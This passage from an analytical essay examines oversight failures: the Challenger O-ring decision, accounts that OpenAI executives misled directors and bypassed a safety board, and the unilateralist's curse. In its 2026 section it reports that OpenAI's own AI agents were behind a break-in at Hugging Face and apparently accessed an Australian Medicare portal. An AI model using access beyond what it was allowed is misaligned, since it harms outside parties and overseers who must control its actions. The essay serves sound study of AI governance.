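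At about 8:45 that evening the engineers presented their charts by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Somebody on the line pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He later accepted that he might have said something about having to wait until April.

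Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private, and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision, reasoning that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal if the first failed. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

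Lund told the Rogers Commission why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening its managers found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail. They couldn't, because they lacked the data, so the launch was supported by a gap in the evidence that would previously have been a reason to wait.

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, and briefly discussed ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about temperature and had since resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain of launch approval and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. At nine the managers responsible for the launch met and discussed ice again. Thiokol's initial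 advice not to launch had reached Lucas only as a resolved concern, and it did not come up at the meeting.

The temperature was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He had the benefit of hindsight, but Hardy's remark supports his claim, since even a manager who thought the objection was wrong would not have overridden it.

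### How a flaw becomes normal

One early explanation was groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group's tendency to put harmony before judgement. Astronomy, a popular science magazine, recounts how social scientists matched his eight symptoms to the launch. For example, NASA was overconfident because it had never lost a crew in flight, and the engineers who objected were easy to stereotype because they worked for an outside firm. Groupthink fits the evening only in part, since people who want harmony above all don't spend two hours arguing over charts. It better explains the end of the call, when nobody answered Reinartz. Robert Ebeling, who had called the first meeting of worried engineers that afternoon, did not confront the managers that night. Ten years later, according to the Online Ethics Center, he said he should have done more.

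The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the explanation in the years before the launch. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* introduced the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from expected performance so often that they stop seeing it as a departure. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan describes a sequence of decisions that recurred from launch to launch. Engineers found damage to an O-ring after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, they used the level of damage they had accepted as the standard for judging the next case.

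If, for example, engineers accept damage up to 20% worse than the last damage they accepted, then after five rounds the limit can reach 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times the original. Each review looks cautious because it allows only a small change, so only someone who compares the latest limit with the first will notice the drift.

O-ring damage gave the engineers only a weak signal of danger. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, suggesting that a repair had worked, and other damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. As the damage became common, it began to look like the way boosters normally behaved. Engineers also had many other parts to attend to, since over 700 shuttle parts were in the same risk category. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because without them the boosters sank and NASA lost money, whereas eroded O-rings had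 no serious economic consequences. The network traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026 may have been a similarly weak signal.

Vaughan also found that the engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the earlier assessments that judged the O-rings safe enough to fly, and senior officials relied on those assessments. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but the top review had two pages and ten minutes. By then the doubts and contradictory data were gone. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides and summarises its work hides the seriousness of a problem, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

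### Did the managers withhold a warning or follow the rules?

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on managers. It found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and that Thiokol's management reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. In 1985, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after finding damage to one of the backup rings. The Commission was disturbed that Mulloy had then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

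Vaughan chose Challenger as an example of misconduct, expecting to find that managers had broken the rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she concluded that the three most controversial violations she had selected were not violations. The commissioners had taken a waiver to mean that Mulloy ignored the constraint. But in NASA's procedures, a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that somebody had done the review and allowed an exception. Vaughan decided that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

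Her point about waivers persuasively defends Mulloy's honesty, but it doesn't show that the procedure was any good. A safety rule gives senior managers little protection if one project manager can waive it six times without their knowledge. The Commission made nearly the same criticism when it complained that no system forced all levels of management to consider waivers.

The night before the launch is harder to judge. Mulloy testified that the dispute was a matter for his own level, that the participants had settled it, and that the launch broke no formal criterion. Aldrich replied that the programme's rules required managers to bring critical problems to him, and through him to Moore, but he assumed that Marshall's managers hadn't thought this one critical. The evidence most awkward for those managers is that Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, advised Reinartz early that evening to alert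 Aldrich, and Reinartz admitted that he himself decided not to. But Lovingood had given this advice partly because Thiokol might recommend against launching. Once Thiokol changed its position, Reinartz could honestly have thought there was nothing left to report.

The testimony establishes that Reinartz and Mulloy heard engineers argue for hours that a launch was unsafe and didn't think their superiors had to hear about it. It doesn't establish that either man knew Aldrich needed the information, so it doesn't prove concealment. The two accounts are closer than Vaughan suggests. The Commission wrote that the managers apparently did not believe the erosion was critical, and that in a procedural sense NASA had followed its review process.

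### What each account implies for prevention

If managers knowingly withheld the warning, an organisation can deter others by replacing those responsible, requiring managers to report disputes and keeping records that would expose an omission. In the earlier model, these measures raise the chance of detection and the penalty, but neither change has much effect on people who don't believe they are hiding anything. If Vaughan is right, the organisation has to change what its staff regard as normal, for instance by comparing each new flaw with the original design limit and having people without a stake in the schedule re-examine risks that everyone has accepted. A rule that every initial recommendation against launching must go to top management, even if it is later withdrawn, would help in either case because it doesn't depend on a manager's honesty or judgement of what matters.

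More channels would not necessarily have helped. Aldrich listed several others through which he might have learned about the O-rings. One was NASA's log of flight anomalies, but the booster project believed the erosion was acceptable to fly with and therefore did not class it as an anomaly, so nobody logged it. Another was the budget for new test joints, which went from Marshall to headquarters without passing through his office.

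Vaughan's *System Effects* reviews what NASA did next. The Commission recommended changes in personnel, organisation or training to end managers' tendency not to report upwards, and an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA transferred some of the managers involved, and the others retired early. It also recorded all anomalies, included engineers at every level of the readiness review and gave astronauts a part in the final decision. But the new safety office never received the authority the Commission intended, and the safety staff at each NASA centre still relied on funding from the programmes they checked. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers again.

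In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept it, much as they had accepted O-ring erosion. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. This supports Vaughan's account but isn't independent confirmation, because she worked on the board's report and wrote one of its chapters, as she acknowledges in *NASA Revisited*. She also cautions that a second accident draws attention to the reforms that failed and away from any mistakes that other reforms prevented.

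The Columbia board wanted a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the pressure on NASA. It was much vaguer about how to change NASA's culture. NASA's habit of putting deadlines first was part of the problem, yet when it advertised in mid-December 2003 for a contractor to change the culture, it at first gave bidders three weeks to apply.

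## What has happened inside AI companies?

The evidence about AI companies is patchier than the evidence about NASA, where the Rogers Commission took testimony from managers at every level of the launch chain. It comes from former directors and employees, reporters who interviewed them, company statements, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's move away from being a non-profit. Nearly all the detailed cases concern OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Other companies may have been more candid with their overseers, or less may be known about them because they have not had to give evidence in a lawsuit.

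### The joint safety board

OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built them into its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold went to the board before its first release and before its use in further products. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product that contained the model.

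Releasing a model above the threshold was therefore a reserved decision, and the safety board was the oversight body. It was separate from the board of directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The directors relied on executives to tell them what the safety board had approved and didn't examine each model themselves.

Outsiders knew little about how OpenAI made safety decisions. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the capability threshold was, how the board reached its decisions, and who could overrule them (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

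### The features of GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4. Altman told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose book about OpenAI is based on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, says that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

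Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, made a more general accusation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on multiple occasions (Fortune, 2024). *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that he withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors took years to act because he could always offer an innocuous explanation. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

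Toner was well placed to know what Altman told the directors, but she voted to dismiss him and has an interest in showing that she was right. The best test of her claim would be to compare the minutes of the directors' meeting with the safety board's list of approvals. Even a clear mismatch would not show whether Altman knew that two of the features had not passed.

The same uncertainty applies to Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. According to the summary of Hagey's account, the directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned it. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. If that is true, he had less reason to hide his ownership, but the directors still needed to know about it to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

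### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, described the test in a New York Times report that June. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first, and that the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

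This was second-hand evidence, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the report more generally, saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

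Microsoft later reversed its denial, according to Warren and Trahan, who cited the New York Times and referred to the company's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. An admission against a company's interest is much stronger evidence than a former employee's recollection of what colleagues told him. Shaw may have passed on a mistake made by the people who briefed him, so the admission doesn't show that he lied. Microsoft's statements also differ on a smaller point. Its 2023 paper says that the joint board's review process, established in 2021, covered GPT-4, whereas Shaw credited a predecessor to the board. The companies may have renamed the group, but an investigator would want to know who approved what, and when.

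Whether the directors knew about India is a separate question. Hagey reports that Altman did not tell them. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. A passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary highly critical of Altman, describes how one director found out. Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that it "was kind of completely ignored". (The passage calls the software an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts call it GPT-4.)

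TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman. But they learned of the test too late to prevent it. They could at most have asked why a partner company was able to run the model before the safety board had voted, and made sure that it couldn't happen again. The same gap may have stayed open for as long as nobody told them.

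### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner says she and her fellow directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". In May 2026 another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

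Both witnesses have reasons to criticise OpenAI. Toner helped to dismiss Altman. Zilis, who was testifying in Musk's lawsuit, works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But their accounts broadly agree, and each woman was describing what her own board knew rather than repeating rumour. The timing of the concern is unclear. Khaleej Times places it while OpenAI was preparing the release, but Toner's account implies that the directors could have complained only afterwards.

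Not telling directors about a release does not necessarily bypass them. Neither Toner nor Zilis is reported as saying that a rule required the company to get the directors' consent to this release, or even to tell them about it. Without such a rule, managers decide for themselves what to mention, and they may leave out something that turns out to be very important. Altman would have been concealing the release if he kept quiet because he expected the directors to object, but he may instead have thought ChatGPT was a minor product and misjudged what they would care about. With a written list of releases that needed the directors' consent, he would not have had to guess.

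### The model that supposedly needed no review

On 6 May 2026 the court in Musk's case played the recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. Futurism notes that she testified under threat of perjury. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not have to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

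Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati then went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel (chief lawyer), and found that he and Altman were not saying the same thing. To be safe, she sent the model through the safety board.

This is the best direct evidence of an attempt to avoid the safety board, because Murati took part in both conversations and gave her account under oath. But she could not testify to what Altman was thinking. She called the difference between Altman's and Kwon's statements "misalignment". Kwon might, for example, have given Altman a guarded answer that Altman took for a yes. Murati now runs a rival company, so she stands to gain from OpenAI's troubles, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing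 him. She described her criticism as "completely management related".

Reporters also disagree about part of her testimony. Khaleej Times says she accused Altman of "creating chaos" among executives, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she accused Musk of this. Both report that she said Altman had undermined her and had not always been truthful. The discrepancy does not affect the account of the safety board, but it is a reason to prefer the deposition itself to any summary of it.

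A false claim of exemption hides more from a safety board than a false test result does. A board that receives a misleading report still knows that the model exists and can ask for more, but if the team believes the model is exempt, the board never gets a chance to ask. Murati's case also shows that members of a project team don't always act together. As the executive in charge of technology, she belonged to the team by the definition used here, but she was the one who checked the claim, in a single conversation with Kwon. An engineer several levels below her might not have known whom to ask, or might not have dared to question what the chief executive said. Requiring a signed note from the lawyers for every exemption would help that engineer.

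Teams can also weaken the review while obeying the rule. Warren and Trahan quote a former employee who described the safety work on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as "rushed and not very solid" because of the shipping date. OpenAI said that month that its safety advisers reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before deployment. Both statements can be true, since overseers who have to decide quickly may keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but lose real authority.

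### The memos and Altman's replies

Some of the evidence against Altman is a pattern of smaller incidents. Before the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the other directors a 52-page memo, part of which a lawyer read out in a deposition. Peters quotes its claim that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had also kept notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They also wrote that neither man's collection contained a single piece of conclusive proof.

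Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose that each of five incidents is twice as likely to occur if an executive habitually deceives people as if he is merely disorganised. If the incidents are independent, all five together are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely if he is deceptive. But they are not independent if the same colleague, already suspicious, chose all five and left out the occasions when the executive was honest. The memos deserve more weight where other people or documents confirm them.

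Several of the New Yorker's cases concern what OpenAI's overseers or senior staff knew about an agreement, and Altman's replies differ from case to case.

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| As OpenAI closed a deal with Microsoft, Altman denied that the contract let Microsoft block mergers, until Amodei read the clause aloud | Altman does not remember this |
| Altman secretly promised to resign as chief executive if Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, thought it necessary; the board learned of this later and was alarmed | All three confirm the pact; Altman disputes how the New Yorker describes it, and Brockman calls it informal and altruistic |
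| The director Holden Karnofsky voted against a new corporate structure, but the minutes recorded an abstention | OpenAI says several employees recall him abstaining, and it provided the minutes |
| Not all directors who joined after Altman's return heard the results of the investigation into his conduct | Altman said he believed that all of them had received oral briefings |

The dispute over Karnofsky's vote is the most instructive of these for anyone designing oversight. According to notes made at the time, he voted no, and a lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further". OpenAI's minutes conflict with those notes, and if the notes are right, somebody altered the record that later overseers would use. The minutes can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute. A signed copy of each director's vote would have resolved it.

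The investigation after Altman's return could have settled some of the other disputes, but OpenAI released no report of it. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, the investigators concentrated on narrow questions of possible criminality. In the New Yorker, an unnamed person with direct knowledge called Altman's statement about the oral briefings a lie. An anonymous accusation is weak evidence by itself, but a written report would have left much less to argue about, since anyone could have checked who received it.

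In early 2024, after the press reported that Altman hoped to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, he told OpenAI staff that safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who jointly led the company's research on controlling very advanced AI, sent him a message urging him not to imply falsely that those teams had approved the plan. Altman's claim could have been literally true, since a team can be looped in by being copied into an email without being asked for its consent.

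Altman has said little about the general charge. When The Verge, a technology site, asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

### What the jury decided

Toner and McCauley also gave evidence in Musk's case, according to Fortune (2026), so several of those who accused Altman of misleading them have done so in court. OpenAI's lawyers defended its record partly by getting one witness, Campbell, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That comparison doesn't show what OpenAI's directors were told, though it may be a fair point about Musk's motives.

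In May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The finding that he missed the deadline does not decide that accusation, let alone whether Altman misled Murati about the lawyers or the directors about GPT-4.

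### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a different case, because OpenAI apparently did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. It attributed the breach to them only around 20 July, roughly two months after its engineers noticed the unauthorised traffic, and outside investigators added further findings later. Before the attribution, OpenAI's executives could not have told their directors or Hugging Face who was behind the attack, so only silence after that point would have been a choice.

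This makes the date of discovery important. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, a 15-day reporting period starting on 20 July would end on 4 August. If the traffic in May had already amounted to a discovery, the deadline would have passed before the break-in happened. A company that is slow to understand its own logs therefore gets more time to report, which gives it a reason not to look closely. Also requiring engineers to report unexplained traffic within a few days would weaken that incentive.

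Ignorance is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's late notice to Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access weeks before it told Australia. The government can't check its own systems or warn anyone affected until it hears about the problem. A company may reasonably want to confirm what happened before it alarms a foreign government, but a preliminary warning can say that the facts are uncertain. The delay makes this a case of late disclosure. Calling it concealment would require evidence that somebody held back the notice to keep Australia from acting on it.

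Google confirmed in September 2026 that events involving its Gemini models had taken place in May. The four-month delay alone reveals little about Google's conduct towards its overseers. Google could have discovered the events in May or in August, and it could have told a regulator privately long before it confirmed them publicly. An investigator would need at least three dates that a public confirmation doesn't provide: when staff first noticed something, when they understood it, and when they told somebody with the power to act.

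### Concealment, late disclosure or failure to notice?

The cases fall into three groups, although some belong to more than one.

| Case | Who lacked the information | Main evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features | OpenAI's directors | Insiders' accounts | Alleged concealment by false statement |
| India test | The safety board | Microsoft's reported admission | Action without consent, disclosed late |
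| India test | OpenAI's directors | Insiders' accounts, one on the record | Alleged concealment by omission |
| ChatGPT release | OpenAI's directors | A former director's sworn testimony and another's interview | Late disclosure; no known rule required consent |
| Claimed legal exemption | Murati, and potentially the safety board | Sworn testimony | Alleged concealment by false statement, which failed |
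| Hugging Face | OpenAI itself, until July | OpenAI's account and later outside findings | Failure to notice |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government | Dates of discovery and notice | Late disclosure |
| Gemini | The public | Google's confirmation | Late public disclosure |

All the alleged concealment took place at one company in 2023 or earlier, while the incidents of 2026 mostly involve delay or ignorance. Anything concealed in 2026 would probably not have been discovered yet, so this difference does not show that companies have become more honest. Former insiders took between one and four years to describe the earlier events in public. Until 2024, OpenAI also used exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

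New documents could also move a case from one group to another. Murati's accusation would become a case of misunderstanding if a note from Kwon turned up that Altman could honestly have misread. The Hugging Face case would become one of concealment if a message from May showed that a manager at OpenAI understood the strange traffic and told the engineers to leave it out of a report.

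## Why should one group not decide alone, even if it means well?

Some people who bypass an oversight body sincerely believe that their model is safe and that the world needs it. Even if they have told no lies and want only what is best for everyone, there is a statistical reason not to let them decide alone. Other reasons would apply even if they had judged the risk correctly.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

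In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that something similar, which they call the unilateralist's curse, happens when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. The step goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

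In their model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of N actors sees only V plus her own random error, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. If each actor has a chance p of going ahead with a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead only if her error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five actors can each act alone, all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, so somebody goes ahead 58% of the time. If the five take a majority vote instead, at least three have to make the same mistake, and the chance that the group goes ahead falls to 3%.

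| Actors able to act alone | Chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 | Chance for a step worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless, and each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But a pessimistic actor does nothing, which doesn't cancel out what an optimistic one does. Adding people moves the highest estimate further from the truth, even though it makes the average more accurate.

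Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The figures hold only if the actors' errors are independent. If all five actors rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be right or wrong together. The chance of a mistake is then 16% whether they act alone or vote, so a vote protects a group only to the extent that its members have different evidence or interpret it differently.

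### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position who cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is deliberation, in which the actors share their evidence and reasoning and try to agree. This is often slow, people may not know who else is in a position to act, and well-informed people can still disagree. Sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous. For example, if scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they would not be able to ask every virologist in the world whether to publish the discovery.

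An actor can also discount her own estimate, as a prudent bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth. Her choice makes a difference only if everybody else holds back, so she should value the step as if they had. Their reluctance would be evidence that she has overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best rule when the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve, centred on zero and as wide as that of the errors. Two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only if it exceeds 1. With four actors, this rule reduces the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

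People seem to be bad at this kind of correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which people made offers to a seller who accepted only if the offer was high enough. Acceptance was a sign that the item was less valuable. Buyers who fully allowed for this would have offered about 3.00, but the average offer was 3.78. In a version where overlooking the sign made no difference, the average was 2.03, close to the ideal of 2.00, so the buyers weren't simply careless. A laboratory auction is very different from the release of an AI model, but the result is a reason not to rely on people to discount their own judgement.

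Deferring to a group procedure is less demanding for the actors. Even an arbitrary procedure helps. If only the tallest of the five actors may decide, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and customs where these work, and otherwise a majority vote. An actor who can't consult the others can imagine how they would vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until the following February, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines.

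Deferring doesn't require anyone to change her mind, a point Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An engineer can still believe that the safety board is wrong, and tell it so, while obeying it.

They leave open who should have a vote. Counting only those able to take the step may bias the result, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have gained the ability. For example, researchers who consider the most advanced AI models too dangerous to build are less likely to work at AI companies. A company's senior engineers may therefore vote quite optimistically, even if each of them is honest and thinks independently.

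### Teams, reviewers and rival companies

Suppose five teams at an AI company can each connect a new model to the internet. If each team decides for itself, the most confident team in effect decides for the whole company. Making the connection a reserved decision leaves one chance of a mistake instead of five.

The same arithmetic applies to a single team that gets several attempts. If an executive needs approval from only one of five independent reviewers, the chance that at least one will approve a step worth −1 is again 58%. A team that reopens a rejected proposal every month may eventually get it approved in the same way, without the model becoming any safer. An oversight body should therefore ask what has changed since the last refusal and who else has already refused.

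A good procedure inside each company doesn't remove the curse between companies. Suppose five companies each put the step to a majority vote of five independent people. Each company has only a 3% chance of approving it, but the chance that at least one does is about 15%. Bostrom and colleagues note the same problem with national laws, since the country that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that the curse may apply to developing AI far more capable than people, with the least cautious developer determining the outcome.

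Like the well-meaning actors in the model, rival companies may misjudge the common good, but they may also have a private reason to neglect it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, assumes that the winner gains a large advantage but that a catastrophe harms everyone, winner and loser alike.

A company might argue that a release by a careful developer is safer than a release by a careless one. The unilateralist model leaves this out, because in the model a step has the same value whoever takes it. The argument may well be true of some companies, but any company can make it, and the one that overestimates its own carefulness is the most likely to act on it.

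### What if the group is right about the risk?

A laboratory might want to run an experiment that would save 2,000 lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so on average the experiment would save more lives than it takes. Even if the laboratory has calculated this correctly, the million people could still object that nobody asked them.

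*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that work out by themselves what would be best for everyone. It argues that a solution imposed by one party can lack legitimacy even if that party predicts the consequences correctly.

One difficulty with the consent argument is that everybody imposes some risk on strangers without asking them, as drivers do whenever they pass a pedestrian. But the risk from each driver is small, most pedestrians benefit from roads, and they can vote for the politicians who set the speed limit. Nobody could ask every person on Earth about a new AI model, so consent to a catastrophic risk would also have to come through laws and public institutions. A company's safety board can't consent for the public, because the public didn't choose the board and can't dismiss it. The consent argument is therefore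 stricter than the unilateralist's curse, since it would count against a company even if all its staff agreed.

Another reason is that some decisions can't be undone. Suppose releasing a model has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. The average benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so releasing it seems better than abandoning it. But if a year of further tests would reveal the outcome, and the delay would lose 1 unit of good, the company could wait and release the model only if it was beneficial. The average benefit would then be 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. An immediate release can therefore be the worse choice even if nobody has made a mistake.

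If the company could withdraw a harmful model after only 2 units of harm, releasing it at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than waiting. So the case for waiting is much stronger for publishing a model's weights than for offering a service that the company can switch off. Waiting also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the year of tests revealed nothing, the delay would waste 1 unit. A group that takes an irreversible step alone makes this choice for everybody, including people who would have used the year to look for the flaw.

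### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos from which twin girls were born. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The girls could pass any change he made to their children.

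The organisers of an international summit in Washington had already concluded in 2015 that researchers should not use edited embryos to start a pregnancy, according to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) reports that the 2015 committee called any clinical use of such editing irresponsible. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes that committee as saying that no proposed use yet met its criteria for safety, oversight and public agreement, but that people should revisit the question regularly.

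*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal Science, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Several groups in China had already edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, and one had edited the same gene. Some of these groups could probably have attempted a pregnancy with the help of a fertility clinic. In early 2017 He Jiankui told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible, but five weeks later he applied for ethics approval to do it.

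Seven members of a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee had apparently signed the application. After the births became public, the hospital said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the application. In January 2019, investigators from Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had used forged ethics papers and had substituted healthy people's blood tests for those of the volunteers, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). In August 2019, Cohen pointed out that the authorities had released no proof and that He had not publicly admitted anything.

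The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that a court also found He Jiankui had misled doctors, who unknowingly implanted the edited embryos. He pleaded guilty, and in December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). By then a third gene-edited baby had been born. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The verdict and plea make the forgery much better established than it was in January, but the court heard the case in private, so outsiders can't examine the evidence.

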